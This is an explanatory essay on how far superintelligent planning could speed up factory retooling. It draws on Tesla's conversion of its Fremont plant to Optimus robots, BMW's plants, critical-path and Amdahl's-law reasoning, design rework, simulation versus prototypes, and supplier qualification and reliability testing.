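# Whether superintelligent planning could shorten factory retooling

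## What retooling involves and how faster thinking could shorten it

Retooling means equipping an existing factory to make a different product. It starts with the decision to switch and ends when the plant steadily makes the new product at the rate and quality its owners planned. Car makers do a mild version every few years, when a new model replaces an old one. Retooling is harder when the old and new products have little in common. American car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, and in 2026 Tesla removed two car lines from its factory in Fremont, California, to make humanoid robots there.

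Some factory equipment, such as cranes, compressors and standard robot arms, can be used to make almost any product. Much of the rest is tooling, equipment made for one product, such as the dies that press its sheet metal, the moulds that shape its plastic and the fixtures that hold its parts still. A new product needs new tooling, and usually new suppliers and software.

AI forecasters disagree about how long all this will take. AI systems can now do much of the work that engineers do at a computer. Some forecasters expect a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best people at all cognitive work, and works faster and in many copies) to convert car plants to making robots within months. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) guess that superintelligent managers would convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World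 War. They call this guess reasonable but very uncertain. Sceptics doubt it because somebody still has to cut the steel, ship the machines and run the parts until they wear, and a cleverer planner would not obviously speed up any of that. The two sides disagree about how much of a retooling is thinking, and how far better thinking can change the rest.

### Six stages at one plant

Tesla's Fremont factory is a good example because its change from cars to robots is recent. Much of the record comes from Tesla itself, and its targets are not evidence of what the factory has achieved. According to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk announced the end of the Model S and Model X cars in January 2026. Tesla's Optimus robot takes their place, and the company's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives the new line a design capacity of a million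 robots a year.

Design comes first, and it covers both the product and the line that will make it. Engineers settle the shape and tolerances of each part, then decide which station will fit it, in what order and with what tooling. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. In April Musk described the third version as nearly ready to show, with only its appearance left to finish. In October, with the line already running, he told investors that parts of the design were still changing. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that a Tesla engineer on the same call named the hand as one of the hardest areas, along with custom gears of doubtful reliability. A late change such as a new gear can require a new fixture, perhaps a new supplier, and another round of trials.

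The next step is to qualify suppliers, who must prove that their parts and processes meet the specification repeatedly. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, transcribed by AllMind AI, Musk compared the Optimus robot with an electric car. A car maker can go to existing suppliers for wheels, side mirrors and windshield glass, but Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to build one or make the parts itself. One important part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force at a robot's joint. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, a humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers, and no other component comes as close to limiting how many robots the world can make.

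Then somebody has to make the tooling, the machines, and the automated cells in which robot arms and machines work together. For Fremont, 财联社 reported a main line bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the motor units that move the joints) and other components.

Installation begins with removing the old line. On an April call, published in *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026), Musk explained that Tesla dismantled the lines for basic parts first, while workers were still assembling cars from stock, and left final assembly until the last car was done. The next steps are to install the new machines, connect their wiring and communications, and test each one. Musk allowed "several months" for this half of the job.

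Debugging follows, beginning with commissioning, in which engineers switch on the installed equipment and correct it until it works as one line. The start of production is when the line makes its first units for sale or use, and the ramp-up is the climb from there to the planned rate and quality. In September, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had risen roughly tenfold over recent months, but that the hands and the automated equipment were still causing trouble. A month later Tesla announced its first robots of production quality and labelled the line "Early Ramp". *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) noted that the company still gave no output figure.

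The sixth stage is training the workforce. Denain and Rivière judge that most jobs in a robot factory don't require highly advanced skills, so workers could be trained during a year of construction. They were writing about new factories, but the same reasoning should apply to an old plant that already has trained staff.

These stages overlap a great deal, because design, supplier work and equipment making can all go on while the plant still builds the old product. For example, BMW opened a press shop in June 2024 as part of its $1.7 billion retooling of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That was about two years before the new X5 it would stamp parts for reached the line, according to *Retooling on the move at BMW Spartanburg*, a report in the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, though the shop had another model to serve in the meantime. The overlap looks smaller at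 Fremont. In April, while the plant was still building cars, Tesla described the first robot lines as "being installed", but it wrote in the same document that preparations for the factory would begin shortly.

Some steps cannot overlap. Workers cannot install a machine where the old line still stands, debug a station before it has power, or tune a line with parts that the supplier has not delivered.

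### Plant downtime and project length

The time a plant stands idle is a poor measure of a retooling project, because so much happens before the old line stops and after the new one starts. Yet it tends to be the number in the headlines. For example, the title of a Taiwanese report from July, 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026), includes the figure "46 days". Crews spent those days on demolition, breaking up concrete pits and removing robot arms and conveyors, and began laying steel reinforcement for the new floor.

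In April, Musk hoped to go from the last car to switching on the new line in four months, which he called an "insanely fast speed". By 2 July, 财联社 was describing the four-month conversion as done, although the last cars had left the line less than two months earlier, in early May. Later in July, Tesla wrote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it was still installing the robot lines. Tesla announced the start of production on 21 October, when most of the line was in place. At that point, Musk expected to need at least another year to reach the planned rate of about 20,000 robots a week.

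| Span at Fremont | Length |
|---|---|
| Removing the old assembly line | 46 days |
| Last car to start of production, as Musk hoped in April | about 4 months |
| Last car to start of production, as it turned out | 5½ months at most |
| Last car to planned rate | 17 months at least |
| Public announcement to planned rate | 21 months at least |

The downtime is about a quarter of the project measured from the announcement, and a smaller share if earlier design work is included. Tesla warns alongside its capacity figures that "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate".

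Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American assembly plant today takes 6 to 10 months, and 8 to 10 for Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9, so retooling offers less of an advantage there. Their retooling figures cover the conversion of the plant but leave out most of the product design before it and the ramp-up after it. With those included, Spartanburg and Fremont both suggest roughly two years or more from decision to steady output. Two plants are thin evidence, and retooling for a product closer to the old one would be faster.

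Any claim about speed must be tied to one of these spans. A speed-up is the ordinary duration divided by the shortened one, so cutting 24 months to 12 is a speed-up of 2. Downtime can be cut sharply without shortening the project. For example, a company could assemble and test its entire new line in a warehouse next door, then move it in over a few weeks. The plant would lose very little output of the old product, but the new product might arrive no sooner.

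### Five kinds of time

To see what a better planner could shorten, it helps to sort the time in a project by what is going on during it.

Thinking time is spent on design, planning, programming, diagnosis and decisions, such as working out why a gripper drops one finger joint in fifty. Making time is spent on physical work, such as milling a mould out of a block of steel or pouring a floor. Moving time is spent on transport, such as getting a production line bought in Germany to California. Testing time is the time that trials take to run. Musk wants to be sure that an Optimus does not wear out after a month of use, and the simplest way to find out is to use one for a month. Engineers can get an answer sooner by loading the joints harder, but then they have to show that the harsher test predicts ordinary wear. Waiting time is spent in queues and on approvals, such as when a toolmaker has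 other customers' orders to fill first or a building permit has yet to be approved.

Almost every stage of retooling combines several activities. Fixing a single fault during debugging, for example, starts with testing, as the line runs until the fault shows up. An engineer then finds the cause, a machinist alters the fixture, and the line runs again to test the change. If the altered part has to come from outside, someone also has to move it, and the line will probably have to wait. A schedule may list all of this as "engineering", and an outsider could easily mistake it for thinking.

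Each stage also has a floor, the shortest time it can take with a given technology, however good the planning. For example, a particular milling machine needs a certain number of hours to cut a particular mould. A different way of making the mould has a different floor.

Planning can shorten retooling in four ways. The obvious one is to think faster, so that a control program that took six weeks to write takes an afternoon. The other three do not involve thinking faster.

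Another way to shorten retooling is to avoid mistakes and the rework they cause. At Spartanburg, BMW simulated the retooling in 3D before any physical part reached the line, aiming for an error-free first installation. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that aim but gives no figure for the errors avoided. When this approach works, it saves making and testing time because fixtures don't have to be remade.

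A planner can also put the work in a better order. Tesla's removal of the parts lines ahead of final assembly and BMW's early press shop are examples. Each task takes as long as before, but more of them run at the same time.

The last way is to choose a method that skips a slow step. BMW's new battery plant at Woodruff, near Spartanburg, puts cells straight into the battery housing. Earlier designs needed separate processes to coat the cells and assemble them into modules. Woodruff does neither, so BMW didn't have to order, install or debug the equipment for them. A much better designer would probably have the most room to save time here, but this saving is also the hardest to estimate in advance. A new method also needs its own trials. Woodruff assembled its first trial modules in July 2025 and scheduled series production for October 2026, fifteen months later.

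### The critical path

Saving time on a task does not always shorten the project. Suppose a plant needs one new automated cell, and the job breaks down as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Task | Weeks | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Design the fixture | 4 | at once |
| Cut the fixture | 10 | after the design |
| Program the cell | 6 | after the design |
| Get a standard robot arm delivered | 8 | at once |
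| Prepare the floor | 5 | at once |
| Install everything | 2 | after all of the above |
| Trial runs | 4 | after installation |

The tasks add up to 39 weeks of work, but the job takes 20 because several run at the same time. The critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another, sets the length of the project. Here it consists of designing the fixture (4 weeks), cutting it (10), installing it (2) and running the trials (4).

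If an AI wrote the control program instantly, the job would still take 20 weeks, because the program was already due to be finished four weeks before the fixture. If the AI also designed the fixture instantly, the job would take 16 weeks, so eliminating all ten weeks of thinking tasks would shorten it by four weeks.

Suppose instead that the thinking stays slow, but somebody finds a way to make the fixture in 3 weeks rather than 10. This saves four weeks rather than seven, because the fixture is ready after seven weeks but the program is not. The critical path now runs through the programming, so faster programming would help. Instant programming would cut the job from 16 weeks to 14, with the robot arm's arrival then setting the limit.

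Real projects work the same way, but with thousands of tasks. In April Musk said that Optimus production would move as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among the 10,000. On that account, a planner who speeds up 9,999 parts gains nothing if the last one is late. But a good planner could identify the late part early and start a second supplier on it, which takes little thinking time and may save months of waiting.

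### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives a quick estimate of what faster thinking alone can do. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them, so the remaining part soon dominates. The usual statement is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that gets faster, s is the factor by which it gets faster, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

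Suppose half of a 12-month job is thinking (f = 0.5). If thinking becomes ten times as fast, those six months shrink to 0.6 and the job takes 6.6 months, a speed-up of about 1.8. If thinking becomes instant, the other six months of work remain and the speed-up is 2, so going from ten times faster to instant saves less than three weeks. If only a quarter of the job is thinking, instant thinking leaves 9 months of work, a speed-up of 1.33. For faster thinking alone to give a fivefold speed-up, thinking would have to fill at least 80% of the original time if it became instant, and about 89% if it became ten times as fast.

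The share f has to come from the critical path. In the automated cell example, thinking makes up 10 of the 39 weeks of tasks, but only 4 of the 20 weeks that determine the finish date. With f = 4/20 and instant thought, the formula gives a speedup of 1.25, which matches the drop from 20 weeks to 16. A share taken from engineers' timesheets or payroll could be much too high or much too low.

A more serious problem with applying the formula to factories is that it holds the other part of the job, 1 − f, fixed. That is reasonable for a computer program, where speeding up one part leaves the calculation in the slow part unchanged. In a factory, however, planning determines what physical work has to be done. Suppose that two of the six months of physical work in the 12-month job are spent on rework, such as recutting a die that came out wrong or moving a station that did not fit. A planner who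 thought instantly and avoided this rework would finish in four months, a speed-up of 3 rather than the maximum of 2 given by the formula.

A second factor repairs this. Let p be the factor by which better planning shrinks the making, moving, testing and waiting on the critical path. Then

S = 1 / ((1 − f)/p + f/s)

and Amdahl's law is the case where p = 1. In the job just described p is 1.5, since six months became four. With half the job thinking, and the thinking instant, a fivefold speed-up needs p = 2.5: the six months of physical work would have to shrink to 2.4. Avoided repeats, a better order of work and skipped steps would have to supply all of that, and the floors of the remaining steps limit how far they can go.

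## Designing the product and the production line

Before anyone can order a die or a machine, engineers have to decide what the product's parts will be and how the plant will make and assemble them. For a bracket in a robot's forearm, they choose the shape, material and tolerances, which are the largest errors in each dimension that still let the part work. Then they pick a process. A milling machine can cut the bracket from a block of aluminium with little special equipment, but slowly. Casting takes far less time per bracket, but it needs a mould and usually leaves a rougher surface, so a tight tolerance may still require some milling.

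Engineers have to design the line as well as the product. At Tesla's planned rate of about 20,000 robots a week, a single main line running 120 hours a week would have to finish one every 22 seconds. Engineers would have to split a one-minute job across three stations or build three copies of the station. They also have to arrange the stations so that parts arrive in the right places, divide the work between people and robot arms, and plan each arm's motions so that it doesn't hit anything.

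### Why design work repeats

Design takes months largely because these decisions depend on one another. Suppose the elbow needs a stronger gear, which is 3 mm wider. The housing has to be bigger, so the old fixture no longer holds it. The new fixture blocks the path of the arm that tightens the bolts, and the detour pushes the station past its 22-second limit. The easiest fix may be to move a bolt, which changes the housing again.

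*A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) maps such dependencies in a table, now usually called a design structure matrix. Each task has a row and a column, and a mark shows where one task needs information from another. If the dependencies all run one way, engineers can do each task once, in order. If they form a loop, someone has to start from a guess and redo the work when the missing information arrives.

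Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, extended the table into a model of how quickly the rework dies down. In its simplest form, each round of work forces engineers to repeat a fraction r of it. The first round counts as 1, the second as r, the third as r², and so on:

total work = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the project takes the equivalent of 2 full rounds of work. Reducing r to 0.1 cuts this to 1.11 rounds, which makes the project 1.8 times as fast without anybody working faster. At r = 0.9 it takes 10 rounds, and at r = 1 or above it never finishes, because every change creates at least as much work as it completes.

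The full model has a separate fraction for each pair of tasks. Suppose that designing a part and designing its fixture each take one week at first. Redoing the fixture forces engineers to repeat 40% of the work on the part, and redoing the part forces them to repeat 60% of the work on the fixture. The two tasks then take 3.9 weeks of work rather than 2. If the engineers agree the clamping points at the start so that fixture changes never affect the part, the total falls to 2.6 weeks, even though changes to the part still cause as much fixture work as before. *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques*, a tutorial on these methods, explains how to use the same mathematics to identify the tasks that engineers will have to redo most often. Smith and Eppinger tried the model on the development of a car's brake system.

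The simple formula counts work, which is a poor guide to time when a round includes a prototype. Engineers who change a tenth of a gearbox may only need to redo a tenth of the drawings, but they still have to build the new gearbox and run the whole endurance test again. To see how much this matters, suppose that the first round takes 8 weeks of thinking and that every round needs 6 weeks to build and test prototypes. The engineers stop when another round would repeat less than 5% of the original work. (These numbers are invented too.)

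| Case | Rounds | Thinking (weeks) | Building and testing (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, ordinary thinking | 5 | 15.5 | 30 | 45.5 | 1 |
| r = 0.5, instant thinking | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1.5 |
| r = 0.1, ordinary thinking | 2 | 8.8 | 12 | 20.8 | 2.2 |
| r = 0.1, instant thinking | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 |
| Right first time, instant thinking | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7.6 |

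In this example, ordinary engineers who make fewer mistakes finish well before engineers who think instantly but make the usual number. A fivefold speed-up is possible only if no second prototype is needed. So an AI designer's speed matters less than how often its designs work when built.

### What simulation has saved

Engineers have been trying to reduce rework for decades, mostly by using computers to find problems earlier. Thomke and Fujimoto (2000), in *The effect of "front-loading" problem-solving on product development performance*, call this front-loading. For example, Boeing and Chrysler used digital mock-ups, which are computer models of the whole product, to find parts that would interfere with each other. Without these models, engineers sometimes discovered such clashes only during or after the first full-scale assembly. In a field study at Toyota, Thomke and Fujimoto found that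 a systematic effort had moved both the discovery and the solution of problems to earlier stages.

Some Japanese car makers cut their engineering lead time from about 30 months to about 20 in the mid-1990s, and front-loading was probably an important cause. Front-loading involved more than software. Thomke and Fujimoto also recommend written reviews of finished projects, so that the next team doesn't repeat the same mistakes. An AI that had read every such review might be very good at helping teams avoid them.

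BMW's Virtual Factory, a set of digital copies of more than 30 plants, is a more recent example. Before each launch, BMW has to check that the new car will fit through the existing line without hitting anything. Workers used to guide a real car body through by hand, often over several weekends, and in the paint shop they sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks first. Schmerbeck reports in a company press release, *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, that the physical check took almost four weeks and the simulation that replaced it takes three days.

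That makes the collision check about nine times faster, and the gain comes from replacing a physical test rather than from faster thinking. It applies only to that check. BMW projects that the Virtual Factory will cut production planning costs by up to 30%, but gives no figure for how much sooner a car reaches production. *BMW sees tomorrow today*, a report by Autocar Professional, describes a virtual factory that was ready two years ahead of series production. With that much slack, finishing a collision check three weeks earlier might not bring the launch forward at all.

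There is also good evidence that better software doesn't always make projects faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* draws on data from 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. In the late 1990s, Western companies used more advanced 3D design software and more detailed crash simulations than their Japanese competitors. Yet the Japanese lead in development performance, which had narrowed earlier in the decade, was widening again.

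Timing seems to be part of the explanation. Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations only months after starting the vehicle's layout, while the others started months later. The early models were probably crude, but they made engineers talk to one another and solve problems while changes were still cheap. Japanese engineers also did more of the computer work themselves, whereas Western companies more often passed it to specialists and lost time in the hand-offs. The study compares companies that differed in many other ways, so it can't show how much each habit mattered. But it suggests that an AI would save more time if it ran the whole design process than if a company added it to an otherwise unchanged office.

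### Planning the motions of robot arms

Motion planning shows how much time automation can save on a single task. When several robot arms share a small space, someone has to decide which arm does each job, in what order and along what path, and each choice affects the others. Lai, Go and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBallet*, estimate that this usually takes hundreds or thousands of hours of manual work. Their system, from Google DeepMind, University College London and the robotics company Intrinsic, does a version of it in seconds.

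Researchers trained a neural network for several days on simulated work cells with random layouts, rewarding it for each task an arm completed. The network could then plan for new cells with up to eight arms, 40 tasks and 30 obstacles. The best earlier automated method they cite handled five robots and ten tasks. On smaller problems, with four arms and 20 tasks, the network's plans took about as long to carry out as those from a far slower search that tried every order of tasks. The researchers also ran plans for four arms on real robots.

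The tasks were simpler than factory work. An arm only had to bring its tip to within 2.5 cm and 15 degrees of a target and hold it there for half a second. It didn't pick up or fasten anything, and any arm could do any task in any order. On a real line, the bracket has to be in place before the bolts go in, and 2.5 cm is too imprecise for inserting a bolt. Lai and colleagues expect that engineers could refine the plans to any precision and add rules about order, but they leave the ordering rules to future work. They also didn't compare their system with human planners on the same cell, so the comparison with hundreds or thousands of hours is rough.

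Even a full version might not directly shorten a project by much. A thousand hours of work takes one programmer 25 weeks but a team of four about six, and they can work while toolmakers are still cutting the fixtures. A fast planner is probably more useful for comparing layouts before the robots are installed. When Lai and colleagues let an optimiser move the arms and replan each time, the best positions cut the time to complete the tasks by up to 33%. On a line that allows 22 seconds per station, a saving of that size would bring a 30-second job down to 20, so the plant would need one cell for it instead of two and would have less equipment to order, install and debug.

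Estimates for a whole car are much more modest. According to NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*, the design company IAT Automobile Technology and China's car makers' association expect AI to cut the development of a new model in China from about 24 months to 18, a speed-up of 1.33. They expect AI to help with tasks such as reviewing a digital mock-up, in which engineers now check tens of thousands of components by hand. The estimate assumes AI like today's, used in today's companies, so it is not a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

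### Chinese and Western development times

Chinese car makers show how much time a company can save with ordinary engineers. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* finds that China's new electric-car makers take about 24 months from concept to launch, while other car companies take 40 to 50, which makes the Chinese companies 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. McKinsey also uses company announcements, outside data and interviews to estimate how many months each of the Chinese companies' practices saves.

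| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulation and automated testing | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and involving suppliers early | 3–4 |
| Starting tooling earlier, with cheap temporary moulds for test parts | 1–4 |
| Fewer models and more reused parts | 1–3 |
| Quick decisions by a small group of executives | 1–3 |

The estimates add up to between 18 and 35 months, but the actual gap is 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap. The rows about organisation, which cover quick decisions and the different approach to suppliers, account for 4 to 7 months, less than a fifth of the slower companies' schedule. The largest saving comes from testing, because the Chinese companies do 65% of it in software, compared with 40 to 50% elsewhere.

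The two groups also differ in other ways. Electric cars have fewer components than petrol cars. Separating software from hardware lets a company fix faults with updates after the sale, which postpones some of the work rather than removing it. The fast companies are young. McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* compares them with other car makers in China, some of which take up to 45 months, so being in China can't be the whole explanation. The fast companies also get more practice. Mwanaspoti's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a Reuters story, cites the consultancy AlixPartners' finding that the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands.

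Some older companies have now caught up, which is better evidence that the methods themselves work. NDTV reports that Volkswagen developed an electric SUV in China in 24 months with the Chinese company Xpeng, and that Renault developed its electric Twingo there in 21. Car makers traditionally took three to four years, according to TechSpot, so Renault was roughly twice as fast. It expects to develop its next small car, the Dacia Hipster, in 16 months.

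Another possible explanation for the Chinese lead is that some companies test less. S&P Global says the established European and American makers trade speed for robustness, with more complex checks on safety, durability and repair. In China, one electric-car maker had to show that a door handle would survive 10,000 uses. It physically tested 2,000 and simulated the other 8,000, according to *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져* (설, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24.

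Some car makers are now trying to develop a car in 12 months. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that this leaves some suppliers only three or four months to develop and verify their parts. Wang Xianbin, of Gasgoo's research institute, warned that verification is the only thing left to cut once a late project has cut everything else. Doubling the speed of design therefore looks achievable without superintelligence, but companies may have reached some of the fastest times by skipping tests they should have run.

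### What engineers still have to test

Engineers trust a simulation when they know the shapes and the physics is simple, as with a car body passing through a paint shop. They trust it less for wear, fatigue, contact and friction. A fatigue crack often starts at a flaw too small to appear in any drawing. Friction changes with surface finish, lubricant, temperature and dirt, and small differences in any of these can determine whether a wet cup slips from a robot's fingers. Engineers can simulate all of these effects, but they need to test real parts to check the results.

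In Gordon's *Digital Prototypes?*, a manager at Toyota, which Thomke and Fujimoto studied, explains that the company cut costs by simulating more and building fewer prototype cars, and then met faults it had never had before. The Prius of 2001 to 2003 had passed hundreds of thousands of simulated miles, but after several years on the road its "check engine" light kept coming on because certain American fuels left carbon deposits on the throttle body. Toyota went back to building more prototypes. The manager calls the Highlander, the first model to benefit, the most problem-free car the company had launched up to then.

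A faster computer wouldn't have found the Prius fault, because the simulation evidently left out what those fuels do to the throttle. A superintelligence might have thought of that effect, and a short test with American fuel could then have checked for it. A few months of ordinary test driving might also have missed the fault, which took years to appear. Some faults only show up with long use, however a company divides its testing between computers and roads. More recently, according to NDTV, batteries in some cars from the Chinese maker Aion reportedly failed after 150,000 km, five times the distance that China now proposes to require in road tests.

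Governments can also require a minimum amount of testing. In October 2026 four Chinese agencies proposed requiring every new car model to cover at least 30,000 km in reliability tests and undergo at least a year of hot- and cold-weather tests, over two winters and one summer. The existing minimum for electric cars and other new-energy models is 15,000 km, which Cao (2026) describes in *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control* as a temporary concession to a young industry. According to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026), the new requirements would apply to approval applications from January 2027.

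A test car that covers 1,000 km a day would finish the required distance in a month. The two winters are harder to shorten, because extra cars or engineers can't make the second one come sooner. A company that wanted to launch in 12 months would have almost no time left for anything else. However, Gasgoo notes that the draft allows off-season tests and climate chambers if the results are no less effective than road tests, though it still requires real cars for conditions that are difficult to reproduce. The minimum testing time therefore depends partly on how well a company can prove that its substitutes work. The rules cover only cars. A robot that works indoors has little need for testing over two winters, but somebody would still have to find out how long its gears and fingers last.

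### Whether better models need fewer prototypes

The record up to 1999 doesn't support the argument that simulations keep improving and a superintelligence would therefore need far fewer prototypes. Across the 72 projects described in MIT Sloan Management Review, the number of prototypes didn't fall significantly overall, and Western companies built at least as many as Japanese ones despite having better software. Some teams with larger simulation budgets built more prototypes, because engineers wanted to check that the simulations were accurate. Their suspicion was sometimes justified, but in other cases, such as crash tests, they wasted money on unnecessary checks. New safety rules may also have required prototypes that teams could otherwise have skipped.

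That record is old, and anecdotes from just after it pointed to savings. McKinsey now estimates that full use of simulation can halve the number of prototypes. An AI designer would also have no old habits to unlearn, although its customers and regulators would still want proof. Prototypes will therefore probably become fewer, at least for products that resemble earlier ones, because engineers can compare the simulation with years of test results, which they would not have for a new kind of robot hand.

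But halving the number of prototypes need not halve the time, because the time depends on how many rounds of testing have to follow one another and how long each lasts. A company that tests ten cars at once finishes no later than one that tests five. Similarly, a machine that opened a door handle every ten seconds would complete a test of 10,000 uses in 28 hours, so cutting the test to 2,000 uses would save less than a day.

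A planner in a hurry might therefore want more prototypes. Instead of building one gearbox, then testing and correcting it five times, a company could build five different gearboxes at once and keep the best. Machine Design's *How to Develop Products like Toyota* describes a similar approach at the design stage, where Toyota's engineers explore several sets of designs early and keep the connections between subsystems loose so that they can change one part without redoing the rest. The 72 car projects also lend some support to using more prototypes, since the companies that simulated earliest also gave their engineers physical prototypes much sooner. With better simulations to choose the candidates, an AI might reduce five rounds to two, or to one when the product is familiar, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build the parts and run them.

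## Choosing and qualifying suppliers

A robot maker buys many of its parts from other companies, so it depends on their schedules too. It has to find a supplier that can make each part, then get proof that the supplier makes it correctly every time. One perfect sample is weak evidence, because the supplier may have chosen it from a batch or cut it with a new tool that will be blunt by the thousandth part.

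### From first enquiry to approval

The buyer looks for companies with the right machines and enough spare capacity, and sends them drawings. The companies reply with a price and a delivery date, and the two sides negotiate a contract. Nearly all of this time is spent thinking or waiting. An engineer might spend two days on a quotation that arrives after three weeks, because other enquiries came first. An AI buyer could write to every gear maker in the world in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for answers unless the suppliers had AI too.

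The chosen supplier then makes samples. Laifual Drive, a Chinese maker of reducers, says in its draft prospectus (2026) that for a custom order its engineers spend one or two days on the customer's needs and about three on modelling the gear and checking its performance. The whole order takes three to four weeks, compared with an industry average of at least two months. This work takes at most about a quarter of the time, so doing it instantly would get the samples delivered no more than 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the time goes mostly to forging, heat treatment, machining and assembly.

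Car makers approve parts through the production part approval process (PPAP), a standard set of trials and documents, and a robot maker would need something similar. The main trial is the run at rate. As Automotive Industries describes it, the supplier makes parts at the full planned rate while the customer's quality engineer watches. The customer then measures and tests a batch. According to Assembly's *Understanding PPAP*, each approved part comes with a warrant, a document that ties it to a particular design, material and manufacturing process. ComplianceXL's *PPAP FAQs* lists a new material, a new sub-supplier and an additional factory among the changes that require a new approval.

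The amount of proof a supplier must provide depends on the risk. A small change may need only a new warrant, while a new product needs far more. In its *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview* for customers, the supplier Gore promises the simplest set of documents in one week and the fuller ones in three to five. ComplianceXL estimates that the whole process takes from a few weeks to several months. That may be enough time for a bracket, which the customer can approve by measuring it, but a reducer may take longer because it must also be shown to last.

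### How many parts to test

Suppose that a fraction R of a supplier's parts are good. The chance that n parts picked at random all pass is Rⁿ. The buyer wants n to be large enough that parts of only this quality would rarely all pass. If C is the confidence the buyer wants, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In Jose's (2023) examples, testing 22 parts without a failure shows 90% reliability with 90% confidence, and testing 59 shows 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 parts, a figure Process Excellence Network also calculates.

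Even 99% reliability is a low standard for each reducer in a robot that has 30 of them. If each reducer has a 99% chance of lasting, and they fail independently, only 74% of robots will avoid a reducer failure. For 99% of robots to avoid one, each reducer has to be about 99.97% reliable, and proving that takes testing nearly 9,000 reducers without a failure.

A supplier also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. If 99.5% of its parts are good, which is half the failure rate the buyer allows, the chance that all 299 pass is only 22%. At 99.9%, it is 74%. After a failure, the buyer can't just lower the required confidence until the result is acceptable. Accendo Reliability describes one way to save the test by running it until at least five parts have failed and then fitting a curve to their lifetimes. That takes longer, so a designer who leaves a generous safety margin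 could shorten qualification by avoiding failures, without speeding up any test.

### Random failures and wear

Measuring 299 parts may take a day or two, but a life test has to put each part through a lifetime of use. Laifual says its reducers last more than 10,000 hours, which is 417 days of continuous running. If engineers stress them so that they age five times as fast, the test takes 83 days. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of the load, so 1.7 times the normal load is enough to do this. But a harsher test can also cause failures that ordinary use never would, for example by overheating the grease.

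A buyer can sometimes test more parts for less time, depending on how the parts fail. Some failures are random, such as those caused by a robot falling down the stairs, and are as likely in the first hour as in the last. For these failures, only the total number of hours matters, so the buyer learns as much from running 3,000 reducers for 1,000 hours each as from running 300 for 10,000.

The risk of failure from wear rises with a part's age. In a strain wave gear, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its rim. The plug bends the cup twice in each turn, pressing the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring. At 2,000 turns a minute, 10,000 hours of running bends the cup 2.4 billion times. If cracks tend to appear after the first billion bends, running a thousand new gears for a day will not reveal them.

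Engineers often describe both kinds of failure with a Weibull distribution, in which a number β sets how the risk changes with age. It is 1 for random failures and higher for wear. If T is the length of the test and L the required life, the number of parts becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / (ln(R) × (T/L)^β)

CRGRAPH's *Life Time Tests* uses a relationship of this kind, and ReliaSoft explains how to find the combinations of sample size and test length that demonstrate the same reliability at the same confidence. The next table lists these combinations for 99% reliability over 10,000 hours at 95% confidence, with β = 3 as an example of wear.

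| Test length at normal stress | Parts needed, random failures | Parts needed, wear |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 hours (833 days) | 150 | 38 |
| 10,000 hours (417 days) | 299 | 299 |
| 5,000 hours (208 days) | 597 | 2,385 |
| 1,000 hours (42 days) | 2,981 | about 298,000 |

Cutting the test to 42 days takes ten times as many parts if failures are random, but a thousand times as many if they come from wear. The wear case would take more reducers than Laifual sold in 2025. The calculation also assumes that the engineers know β. If one type of crack never appears before 5,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test will miss it no matter how many parts they test.

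### Ways to need less proof

A superintelligence could learn from parts before they fail. Technicians could open a few reducers after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hours, measure the teeth and look for small cracks. The AI could then use physics and the records of earlier gears to predict when the rest would fail. This should work best for steady wear in a familiar design. It is less reliable when the fault comes from a manufacturing error, such as a furnace running too cool one night. According to Laifual's prospectus, a weakness in tooth shape, material, heat treatment, machining or assembly can make a reducer wear faster. A model of the design would show only some of these weaknesses.

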